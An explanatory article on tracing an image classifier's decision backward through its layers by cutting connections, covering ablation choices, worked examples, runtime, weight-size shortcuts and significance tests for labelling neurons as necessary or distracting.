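# Tracing a neural network's decision backward to the neurons that support it and the neurons that hinder it

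## What does it mean to trace a network's decision backward?

Backward tracing explains a single output of a trained neural network. An analyst chooses the output, for example the score that an image classifier gives to "digit 3", and works back toward the input one layer at a time. At each layer, the analyst weakens or removes part of the network, runs the network again on the same images, and records how the score changes. The part supported the output if the score fell and hindered it if the score rose. Although the analyst tests the layers in backward order, each test runs the network in its normal direction, from input to output.

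The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues present a detailed version for image classifiers in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, a 2024 paper from the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV). Understanding it requires some terms from neural networks and the theory of causation.

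### Neurons, weights and class scores

A neural network is arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer contains neurons, and for any given input each neuron has a number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, one weight per connection, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For a whole layer at once, Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes this as

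$$a^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where *a* is the list of activations in layer *l*, *W* the table of weights coming in from the layer before, *b* the biases and *σ* the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly each spot matches it. Ahmad and colleagues treat a whole channel as one unit, so "neuron" here means either a channel in a convolutional layer or a single number in an ordinary layer. In LeNet, the small digit classifier they use for illustration, the first convolutional layer has 6 channels and the last hidden layer has 84 neurons.

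The final layer gives one number per class, the class score (or logit). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ahmad and colleagues measure everything on the raw scores. An advantage is that the raw score for "3" changes only if something feeding into it changes, whereas the probability of "3" can go up merely because the score for "8" went down. But a higher score for "3" does not guarantee that the classifier answers "3", since the score for "8" may have risen further.

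### A causal graph with nothing hidden

In causal theory, a structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. For most systems, such as a disease, researchers have to guess the equations from incomplete data, but for a trained network they already have them. As Bleher explains, the inputs are the variables that come from outside, the activations are the variables inside, and the weights, biases and activation functions make up the equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that once the input and any change made to the network are fixed, all the activations and the output are fixed too. Randomness enters only through the choice of inputs.

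A doctor cannot give a patient a drug and also withhold it at the same time, so one of the two outcomes always remains unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this problem does not arise with neural networks, because researchers can run the same input repeatedly under any change they can think of.

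The change is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(*Z* = *z*). We replace the equation for variable *Z* with the constant *z*, leave every other equation alone, and recompute. This differs from selecting inputs on which *Z* already equals *z*. Images on which a neuron is inactive without intervention probably differ from other images in many ways, and any of those differences could explain a different score.

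The effect of an intervention is the output after it minus the output before it:

$$\text{effect} = \text{output}_{\text{after}} - \text{output}_{\text{before}}$$

When the output is a class score and the effect is calculated as after minus before, as Ahmad and colleagues do, a negative effect means that the disturbed part was helping and a positive effect means that it was hindering. Many others subtract in the opposite order. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, does this, as do *CausAdv* (2024), which removes the filters of an image classifier one by one, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which removes parts of language models. Their signs need flipping before any comparison. The type of output also needs checking, because if it is an error measure instead of a score, a rise after the disturbance means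 that the disturbed part was helping.

A neuron's effect on one image may be peculiar to that image, so researchers take the mean over a set of inputs, called the average effect or average treatment effect. Ahmad and colleagues use images of one class. An average near zero can mean either that the neuron does nothing on any image or that it helps on half of them and hinders on the rest.

A complete causal graph does not by itself explain a network's decision. Bleher notes that if we intervene on single neurons and check only whether anything changes, we find links to all the neurons downstream and so recover the wiring diagram we started with. The useful information is the size and sign of each effect and which output it concerns.

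### Neurons, connections and paths

One can also choose whether to disturb a neuron, a single connection or a whole path. Changing a neuron passes the new value to everything downstream. Changing a connection passes it to one receiving neuron, while the others get the old value. Changing a path lets the new value affect the output only along that route.

In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) formalize these options, with each a special case of the next. They illustrate the middle option with smoking. Suppose smoking affects the heart only through nicotine. Then switching someone to nicotine-free cigarettes has the same effect on the heart as quitting, but the lungs are still exposed to smoke.

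A toy network shows how much the answers can differ. Its two inputs, *p* and *q*, both equal 1. The first layer has *A* = ReLU(*p* + *q*) = 2 and *B* = ReLU(*q*) = 1. The second layer has *C* = ReLU(2*A* − *B*) = 3 and *D* = ReLU(*A* + *B*) = 3. The class score is 3*C* − 2*D* = 3.

| Intervention | *C* | *D* | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Set neuron *A* to 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
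| Cut the connection *A* → *C* | 0 | 3 | −6 | −9 |
| Cut the connection *A* → *D* | 3 | 1 | 7 | +4 |
| Set *p* to 0 along *p* → *A* → *C* → score only | 1 | 3 | −3 | −6 |

*A* helps the score overall, but one of its two connections hinders the score, which a test on the whole neuron cannot reveal. In the last row, *C* receives 1, the value *A* would have had with *p* at 0, while *D* still receives the original 2. Cutting the connection *p* → *A* would have changed what both receive, and the effect would have been −4.

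*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the distributive law to argue for the finer tests in general. One system computes *x*(*y* + *z*) and another computes *xy* + *xz*, so their outputs agree for all values of the three inputs. Telling them apart requires changing the *x* that enters one of the second system's products without changing the *x* that enters the other.

Such split interventions are awkward in medicine because they involve how one patient would respond to two conflicting treatments at once. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen say that experiments generally cannot test the assumptions behind these interventions. They mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, and a neural network is much more like a digital circuit than like a patient.

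Ahmad and colleagues multiply the weights from one neuron to chosen neurons in the next layer by a factor *β*, and call this a "path intervention", or a "path (or edge)" intervention in their supplement. Setting *β* = 0 removes the connections, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens them. The name can mislead, because in Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's terms this is an intervention on connections, and "connection cut" is clearer. Some work on transformers, the architecture behind language models, does intervene on full paths, and researchers call one version of this path patching.

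### What to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a neuron, or taking it out of a running network, means replacing its activation with another value, since the sums in the next layer still need a number there. Zero ablation uses 0. Average (or mean) ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some reference set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, ideally one that differs only in the respect under study. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that must continue "The key" with "is" or "are": the analyst inserts activations from "The keys" and sees which neurons shift the choice of verb. If the other input is chosen at random, the method is usually called resample ablation, and the analyst averages the resulting effects over many draws. In average ablation, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, the analyst instead averages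 the activations first and runs the network once.

Setting a neuron to zero is the simplest way to ablate it, but often the least natural. For example, a neuron whose activation stays between 4.8 and 5.2 on every image carries little information about which image the network is processing, but the next layer's biases were fitted in training to a steady input of about 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes that constant as well as the small variation around it, and the score may drop sharply. Average ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore describes zero as an arbitrary value that there is no reason to consider neutral. The problem is milder for ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero on many inputs. Even then, the combination of activations may be unnatural. Bleher objects that zeroing activations directly puts the network in an overall state that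 no input could produce.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can do harm. Deletion removes the information the component carried, and only this harm shows what the component was for. In what the paper calls spoofing, the new value acts as false information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one or enter states that never occurred in training.

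To measure spoofing, they searched for the constant that hurts the network least and compared its damage with that of zero and the average. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. The best constant carries no information about the sentence either, so the extra damage from the other two, including nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero, came from spoofing.

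This also applies to connection cuts. Setting a weight to zero has the same result as sending zero along that connection, and cutting all of a neuron's outgoing connections zero-ablates it. The basic test of Ahmad and colleagues therefore has the same weakness, and a large effect in that test is primarily evidence about complete removal. More generally, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) stresses, the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, the output measure and the reference inputs, and researchers often don't state these choices.

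### Why researchers wanted more than heat maps

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the output. Ahmad and colleagues object that heat maps don't show how the neurons inside the network interact to reach a prediction, and that they pick up noise and spurious correlations. In one of their examples, a network labels a photograph of a white wolf "Malamute". A heat map might mark the animal's head, but the head would matter for either answer, and the map does not show which channels led the network to the wrong one.

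The first complaint seems to us the stronger of the two. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) shows that methods based on gradients or on perturbing the input are special cases of a causal effect, the effect of changing one input in one image. The heat maps they produce are therefore not merely correlational, as is often said. Their limitation is that they intervene only at the pixels.

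The criticism that a method finds only correlations applies better to another popular tool, the probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which BERT, a language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews with random weights in place of trained ones. A simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. An intervention provides more relevant evidence because it tests whether changing an activation changes the output. However, the paper also lists causal methods among those that can yield plausible explanations of random networks.

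Damaging a part to find out what it does is a much older idea than deep learning. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer the function of a brain region from what goes wrong after an injury. Explicit causal models of networks came in the late 2010s. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (2018), Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues built one over the filters of image classifiers to estimate what would happen if a filter's response were zero. They fitted the model's equations by regression on summaries of each filter instead of using the network's own equations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then defined the average causal effect of an input neuron on an output neuron. They substituted the hidden neurons' equations into the output neuron's, which removed the hidden neurons from the causal graph.

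In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to GPT-2. This method splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were about 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she". To measure how much of this shift passes through a particular neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and gave that neuron the activation it has in the sentence about the man.

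The preprint by Ahmad and colleagues followed in 2023. They compared weights to switches that control the flow of signals between layers, and noted that few researchers had tried to explain networks by manipulating them. They also gave the search a direction by starting at one class score, finding the neurons in the last hidden layer that the score depends on, and then testing the previous layer by cutting only the connections that lead to those neurons.

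## How does the layer-by-layer tracing work?

To trace the score for "3" in LeNet, Ahmad and colleagues start with images of that digit. They assume that the network classifies these images correctly, so the trace describes how it reaches a correct answer. They take the images from one part of the validation data and keep another part for testing the finished graph.

### The procedure

Each neuron in the last hidden layer has one connection to the score for "3". The analyst sets the weight of that connection to zero, runs the images through the network again, records how the score changes on each image, and restores the weight before moving on to the next neuron. A neuron is necessary if cutting its connection lowers the score and distracting if cutting it raises the score, provided the change passes a significance test. Otherwise, the neuron is neutral.

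The necessary neurons become the targets for the next step. In the layer below, the analyst takes one neuron at a time and cuts all its connections to the targets at once, leaving its other connections intact. The analyst still measures the score for "3", not the activations of the targets, and sorts the neurons as before. The necessary neurons of this layer become the next targets, and the process repeats until it reaches the input.

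For neuron *j* in layer *l*, let *w*<sub>*j*</sub> be the list of weights on its connections to the targets in layer *l* + 1. The effect on image *x*, which Ahmad and colleagues call the treatment effect, is

$$\mathrm{TE}_j(x) = \hat{y}_k\big(x;\, do(w_j = u_1)\big) - \hat{y}_k\big(x;\, do(w_j = u_0)\big)$$

Here *ŷ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the raw score for class *k*, *u*<sub>0</sub> is the original list of weights, and *u*<sub>1</sub> = *βu*<sub>0</sub> is the list after the intervention. All other weights in the network keep their trained values. The standard setting is *β* = 0. Partial cuts, with *β* drawn at random from a narrow range, were used only to check whether the same neurons would be found.

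Cutting a connection sets all its weights to zero, and the number of weights depends on the layers it joins. A connection between neurons in two fully connected layers has a single weight, while a connection between two convolutional channels is a small filter with several. When a convolutional layer feeds a fully connected one, a channel connects to each neuron through a separate weight for every position in the channel's map. In each case, the target keeps its bias and its other inputs.

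In pseudocode, the whole trace looks like this:

```
Input: trained network, class k, images X of class k

targets = {score of class k}
for layer l = last hidden layer down to first:
    for each neuron j in layer l:
        for each image x in X:
            before = score of class k on x
            set all weights from j to the targets to 0
            after = score of class k on x
            restore the weights
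            effect[j, x] = after - before
        if effect[j] is significantly below 0: j is necessary
        if effect[j] is significantly above 0: j is distracting
        otherwise: j is neutral
    store the necessary and distracting neurons of layer l
    targets = necessary neurons of layer l

Output: necessary neurons of each layer with their connections,
        and a separate list of distracting neurons
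```

The published pseudocode omits the step that updates the targets, which the paper explains in its text. The method restores the weights after each test, so every test runs on the full network with only one neuron's connections cut. Neurons that the analyst has already labelled distracting therefore remain connected in all later tests.

### A worked example

Consider a small network with two hidden layers. The lower layer has the activations *g*<sub>1</sub> = 2, *g*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *g*<sub>3</sub> = 1 on some image. The upper layer and the class score are

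$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 - g_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2g_2 - g_3)$$

$$y = 2h_1 + h_2 - 1.5h_3$$

This gives *h*<sub>1</sub> = 2, *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *h*<sub>3</sub> = 1 and a score of 3.5. A significance test needs more than one image, so the example sorts the neurons by sign alone.

| Connections cut | Score after the cut | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
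| *h*<sub>1</sub> → *y* | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −4 | necessary |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> → *y* | 4 + 0 − 1.5 = 2.5 | −1 | necessary |
| *h*<sub>3</sub> → *y* | 4 + 1 − 0 = 5 | +1.5 | distracting |
| *g*<sub>1</sub> → *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | −5 | necessary |
| *g*<sub>2</sub> → *h*<sub>2</sub> | 4 + 2 − 1.5 = 4.5 | +1 | distracting |
| *g*<sub>3</sub> → no target | 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 0 | neutral |

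In the first three rows, the targets are *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. Cutting *g*<sub>1</sub> off from both leaves *h*<sub>1</sub> with no input and *h*<sub>2</sub> with an input of −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Cutting *g*<sub>2</sub> off from *h*<sub>2</sub> removes a subtraction, so *h*<sub>2</sub> rises from 1 to 2 and the score rises with it. The connection from *g*<sub>2</sub> to *h*<sub>3</sub> stays in place, so *h*<sub>3</sub> remains at 1. If there were another layer below, *g*<sub>1</sub> would be the only target when tracing into it.

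The neuron *g*<sub>3</sub> has no connection to a target, so there is nothing to cut and its measured effect is zero by construction. It still affects the score through *h*<sub>3</sub>.

A second image, with *g* = (3, 1, 2), shows how averaging works. Its upper layer is *h* = (3, 2, 0) and its score is 8. The last-layer effects for this image are −6, −2 and 0, and averaging them with those for the first image gives −5, −1.5 and +0.75. In the lower layer, *g*<sub>1</sub> has an effect of −8 and *g*<sub>2</sub> again has an effect of +1, so their averages over the two images are −6.5 and +1.

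Weakening a connection does not always have a proportional effect. On the first image, halving the weights from *g*<sub>1</sub> to its two targets lowers the score by 3, which is more than half of the full effect of 5. At half strength, the input of *h*<sub>2</sub> has already fallen to zero, so weakening the weights further cannot lower *h*<sub>2</sub>.

### What the weights alone determine

In the last hidden layer there is a shortcut to the answer. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a bias, so cutting neuron *j* removes exactly one term from the sum:

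$$\mathrm{TE}_j(x) = -\,w_{jk}\,a_j(x)$$

After a ReLU, the activation *a*<sub>*j*</sub> cannot be negative, so the sign of a neuron's weight to the score determines whether the neuron helps (positive) or hinders (negative). The images determine only the size of the effect, which can be zero. In the worked example, *h*<sub>3</sub> is distracting because its weight is −1.5, and no image could make it necessary.

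The first step of the trace is less of a discovery than it may seem, because an analyst could read the signs of the neurons' effects off the weight table and get their sizes from one ordinary run per image, without any intervention. A "distracting" neuron in this layer is also not necessarily a fault. A classifier needs negative weights to tell classes apart, and a neuron that lowers the score for "3" may do so because it raises the score for "8".

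The rule depends on the activation function. ConvNeXt, one of the networks Ahmad and colleagues test, normalizes its last activations, which makes some of them negative. The same ConvNeXt neuron can therefore help on one image and hinder on another.

One layer further down, the weights still settle some cases. With ReLU, every target in the last hidden layer has a positive weight to the score, so a neuron whose weights to the targets are all positive (such as *g*<sub>1</sub>) cannot be distracting, and one whose weights to them are all negative (such as *g*<sub>2</sub>) cannot be necessary. Only neurons with weights of both signs need a test to find out which effect is stronger. From the third-last layer downward, the signs of the weights no longer settle any cases, because a change in a target there affects both neurons in the next layer that support the score and others that oppose it.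 The interventions are most informative in these deeper layers.

### Why cut to the targets but measure at the output?

A neuron may raise one target and lower another, and some targets affect the score more than others. The change in the final score combines these effects into a single number with a clear sign. In the worked example, cutting off *g*<sub>1</sub> lowers *h*<sub>1</sub> by 2 and *h*<sub>2</sub> by 1, and the score falls by 5 because *h*<sub>1</sub> counts double.

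The drawback is that the measured effect includes changes outside the traced graph. Only the first connection is restricted to targets, so when a cut changes a target, the target passes its new value to every neuron it feeds, including those the analyst has labelled distracting or neutral. An effect of −5 for a neuron deep in the network thus means that the score falls by 5 when the neuron's signal to the targets stops, counting all the resulting changes inside and outside the traced graph.

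Ahmad and colleagues say they restrict the tests to targets because testing every connection in a large network would take too long. Most of the time saved, however, comes from cutting a neuron's connections together. LeNet's first fully connected layer normally has 120 neurons, and the layer above it has 84. Testing each connection between them separately would take 10,080 tests, and testing only the connections to 13 targets would take 1,560. Cutting each neuron's connections together takes 120 tests, however many targets there are. Restricting the cuts to targets makes each test measure whether the neuron supports the score through the part of the network that the analyst has already found necessary.

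Two of the same researchers later dropped the restriction in *C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025), a method for shrinking networks. C-SWAP cuts all of a neuron's connections to the next layer, whether or not they lead to important neurons, and measures the relative change in the probability of the true class, using images of all classes instead of one. A neuron is "critical" if cutting its connections has a significant effect for at least one class and lowers this probability on average. C-SWAP removes other neurons as soon as it has tested them, so later tests run on a network that is already smaller. Its tests are broader than those used to trace digit 3 because deleting a neuron safely requires knowing everything it does, not just its contribution to that digit.

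Residual networks such as ResNet18 need extra care because their skip connections add a layer's activations directly to those of a later layer. If the analyst cuts only a neuron's weights to the next layer, its signal can still reach the output through the skip connection, so the measured effect excludes that part of the neuron's influence.

### The graphs for digits 3 and 8

The supplement by Ahmad and colleagues lists the necessary neurons they found in LeNet for two digits, and the table below gives their number. The last column gives the overlap expected from picking the same numbers of neurons at random, assuming the usual LeNet sizes of 16 channels in the second convolutional layer and 120 neurons in the first fully connected layer.

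| Layer | Neurons | Digit 3 | Digit 8 | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 2.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Second convolutional layer | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| First convolutional layer | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The graph for digit 3 contains 32 of the 226 neurons, and the graph for digit 8 contains 33. In the last hidden layer, the graphs share five neurons, numbers 31, 47, 70, 71 and 80. The graphs are more alike closer to the input. All four second-convolutional-layer channels in the graph for digit 8 are also in the graph for digit 3, and the two graphs are identical in the first convolutional layer. This fits the common view that early layers detect simple strokes and edges that many digits share, although two digits are weak evidence for it.

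If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, as it usually does in modern versions of LeNet, its five shared neurons have positive weights to both scores. They raise the scores for "3" and "8" together, so they help the network choose between the two digits only to the extent that those weights differ. A trace for "3" still marks them as necessary.

Ahmad and colleagues also turn the graphs into pictures. For each neuron *i* in layer *l* + 1, they average the signals that it receives from its *J* necessary parents in the layer below:

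$$s_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} f(w_{ji}, a_j)$$

In an ordinary layer, *f* multiplies the activation by the weight. In a convolutional layer, it applies the filter to the channel's map, and Ahmad and colleagues enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image. Their preprint describes how the eight channels in the second convolutional layer respond to different parts of a "3". These maps leave out whatever the distracting parents contribute. In the worked network, the formula gives *h*<sub>2</sub> a value of 2, the signal from *g*<sub>1</sub>, although its actual input is 1 because *g*<sub>2</sub> subtracts 1. The maps may look cleaner than a heat map of the full network partly because they show a different computation.

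### How long a trace takes

Ahmad and colleagues measured how long it took to build one graph, for one class and 100 images, on a 16-core processor with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Network | Training data | Time for one class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 23 s |
| LeNet | CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 27 s |
| ConvNeXt, tiny version | ImageNet (large photographs) | 19 min 3 s |
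| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 32 min 13 s |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 34 min 37 s |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 44 min 6 s |
| ResNet50V2 | ImageNet | 2 h 54 min 1 s |

The total time is roughly the number of neurons times the number of images times the time per run. For LeNet, 226 neurons and 100 images require 22,600 runs, at about a thousand per second. The number of weights doesn't predict the time well. The tiny ConvNeXt has more than twice as many weights as ResNet18 but took little more than half as long.

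These times are practical for a single class, but each class has different targets and so needs its own trace. On the same machine, tracing all ten digits in LeNet would take about four minutes, while tracing all thousand ImageNet classes in ResNet50V2 would take about four months. Ahmad and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes in their evaluation. Running time is also a problem for the later method when layers are wide. Bauvin and colleagues report about 50 minutes for a layer of 2,048 neurons and suggest testing neurons in groups.

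The tracing can skip some computation without losing accuracy. The last hidden layer needs no cuts, for the reason given above. A cut also leaves the activations at and below the neuron's own layer unchanged, so a program can store them and recompute only the activations above that layer.

### Is weight size a safe guide to what to skip?

Ahmad and colleagues also save time on networks with wide layers, such as MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt. In each layer, they leave out the 10% of weights whose norms are closest to the layer's mean. The norm is a single number for the size of a group of weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. They reason that weights near the mean are probably similar, so testing all of them would be redundant.

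Similar size is weak evidence of similar function, because a norm discards the sign of each weight and the pattern the weights form. A filter that detects vertical edges can have the same norm as one that detects horizontal edges. In the worked example, the connections from *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> to *h*<sub>2</sub> have weights of 1 and −1. These are equal in size, but cutting the first connection lowers the score by 1, while cutting the second raises it by 1.

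Researchers who prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller or faster, have studied this question for years. A common rule was to delete the filters with the smallest norms. In *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration*, He, Liu and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this rule works only if norms vary widely and some are close to zero. They found that most norms in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 lay between 0.8 and 1.0, and the smallest was around 0.8, so neither condition held. In such a layer, tiny differences determine which 10% lie closest to the mean.

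He and colleagues also looked for redundant filters, but they compared the filters weight by weight. They picked those with the smallest total distance to all other filters in the layer, reasoning that the others could replace them. This is a better test of similarity than equal norms. But it suits pruning more than tracing, because their network keeps training after each round of removals and can adapt. A trace describes the network as it is, and the network may still use a redundant filter.

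A further difficulty is that weight size is partly arbitrary. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, describe the reason. Multiply all the weights coming into a ReLU neuron, and its bias, by a positive number *λ*, and divide the weights going out by *λ*. The neuron's activation grows by the factor *λ*, the outgoing weights cancel the growth, and the network computes the same function as before:

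$$\frac{v}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda u \cdot x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x)$$

If *λ* is 10 for *h*<sub>2</sub> in the worked network, its incoming weights become 10 and −10, its activation becomes 10, and its weight to the score becomes 0.1. The score is still 3.5, and every effect in the table stays the same. The trace produces the same result for both versions of the network, but a rule based on norms may skip different connections in each.

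*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how much rescaling neurons can change a ranking by weight size. Asiaee multiplied the neurons of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and selected the top half by weight size before and after. The two selections shared 0.36 of all neurons that appeared in either, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves. For a larger network, ResNet-56, the overlap was 0.35, no better than that of the random selections drawn for comparison. A score that multiplied the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared size of its outgoing weights selected exactly the same neurons both times. The experiment shows how badly a size ranking can fail under deliberately extreme rescaling, but it doesn't measure how badly one fails in an ordinary trained network.

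Evidence from ordinary networks is more mixed. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked single weights by size and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only about 25%, compared with 10% for unrelated rankings. But when they changed the largest tenth of the weights in ResNet-18 together, adding the same small constant to each, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth.

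For medium-sized weights, the same disturbance caused a drop of between 3.5 and 5 points, slightly less than for the random tenth. This gives some support for skipping them if the aim is to miss as little as possible on average, but it does not show that any particular medium-sized filter is dispensable. Chen and colleagues caution that their results concern single weights, not whole channels, and that removing one weight from a large network has an effect close to noise.

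Results from pruning whole channels also suggest that weight size is a poor guide to importance. Bauvin and colleagues removed growing shares of four networks and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a higher score means a better choice of what to remove. Averaged over the networks, removal by weight size scored 29.1, barely above random removal at 27.4, and on ResNet-50 it did worse than random. Their full method scored 67.5, but much of that lead comes from removing neurons in steps and retesting. A fairer comparison with weight size uses the causal test alone, with a single ranking made in advance, which scored 39.7. In a separate network for labelling street scenes, removal by size did no noticeable harm for the first few steps, which covered less than 20% of the network, because the removed units had weights near zero. If size is a reliable guide anywhere, it is for weights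 near zero, which can hardly carry a signal, and not for weights near the mean.

The shortcut also becomes a bigger problem as the tracing goes deeper. If the analyst never tests a neuron's connections, that neuron cannot become a target, and any lower neuron that acts only through it will look neutral. Skipping a tenth of the tests saves at most about a tenth of the time. For ResNet50V2, running every test would add some 20 minutes to nearly three hours. An analyst who needs a complete graph would do better to run all the tests, and could then count how many of the neurons near the mean are necessary.

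## When is a measured effect more than chance?

Cutting a neuron's connections to the targets gives one effect per image, and the effects usually differ between images. For example, the score for "3" may fall on 60 images and rise on 40. Ahmad and colleagues use a significance test to decide whether such a neuron counts as necessary, distracting or neutral.

### The test

The network is deterministic, so chance enters only through the choice of images. Another hundred images of a 3 would give a slightly different average. The null hypothesis is that the neuron's average effect over all images of the digit is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, that a random set of images would give a result at least as far from zero as the observed one.

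With *n* images, a mean effect *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{m}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean varies from one set of images to another. With 100 images, a *t*-value beyond about ±1.98 has a p-value below 5%, the significance threshold in all of Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. A neuron that passes this test is classed as necessary if *t* is negative and distracting if *t* is positive. The published paper uses this two-sided t-test. The 2023 preprint uses a z-test, which moves the cutoff to ±1.96 and makes almost no difference with this many images.

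Suppose cutting a neuron changes the score by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over 100 images. The standard error is 0.008, so *t* is −2.5, the p-value is about 1.4%, and the neuron counts as necessary. The p-value is not the probability that the neuron does nothing, although the paper's formula for the criterion, *P*{TE = 0} < *α*, makes it look like one. The neuron may also hinder the score on many images. If the effects follow a bell curve, cutting it raises the score on about 40% of them.

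### No effect, or an ordinary one?

The supplement by Ahmad and colleagues describes the test differently. The test uses the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph", meaning the part of the network between one layer and its targets. The analyst therefore probably compares each neuron with the rest of its layer. If so, the null hypothesis is that the neuron's effect is typical of its layer, not that the neuron has no effect.

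The table compares the two tests on three invented neurons. The mean effects of the neurons in their layer have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Neuron | Mean effect | Standard deviation over 100 images | Test against zero | Comparison with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.08 | *t* = −2.5, necessary | 2.4 standard deviations above average, distracting |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | *t* = −10, necessary | average, neutral |
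| C | −1.0 | 0.5 | *t* = −20, necessary | 2.5 standard deviations below average, necessary |

Neuron A has only a slightly negative effect, but it stands out as unusually unhelpful because most of its neighbours are far more helpful. Neuron B contributes a good deal but looks neutral because its neighbours contribute as much.

The published LeNet graphs help narrow down which test produced them. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 26% of the mean effects in a layer can lie 1.96 or more standard deviations from their average, however they are distributed. The 13 necessary neurons out of 84 in the last hidden layer for digit 3 are within this limit, but the 8 out of 16 in the second convolutional layer exceed it. The comparison in the table therefore cannot have produced the whole graph, but a test against zero could have.

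Comparing a part with its surroundings can still be useful if the analyst chooses the surroundings well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for circuits, the subgraphs of a network that researchers propose are responsible for one behaviour. They added a random path to a circuit, assumed that the path was irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing one of its connections. They repeated this many times to see how large an effect an irrelevant connection can have. They counted a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if the effect of removing it did not stand out from the effects measured on the random paths.

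Two circuits that programmers had built into a network by hand passed, as did two of the four that researchers had found in trained language models. The other two contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from one and about 50% from the other with little change in how well each circuit reproduced the full model.

### Almost every connected neuron has some effect

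The test against zero has a more basic weakness. After a ReLU, a neuron in the last hidden layer with a positive weight to the score can never lower that score, so the average effect of cutting it is exactly zero only if no image of the digit activates it. If any image does, the null hypothesis is false, and the result depends on whether the analyst used enough images to detect the effect.

With the mean effect of −0.02 and the standard deviation of 0.08 from the earlier example, *t* would be −1.25 for 25 images, −5 for 400 and −25 for 10,000. The neuron's label switches from neutral to necessary somewhere between 25 and 100 images, although the network stays the same. A traced graph therefore tends to grow with the number of images used to trace it.

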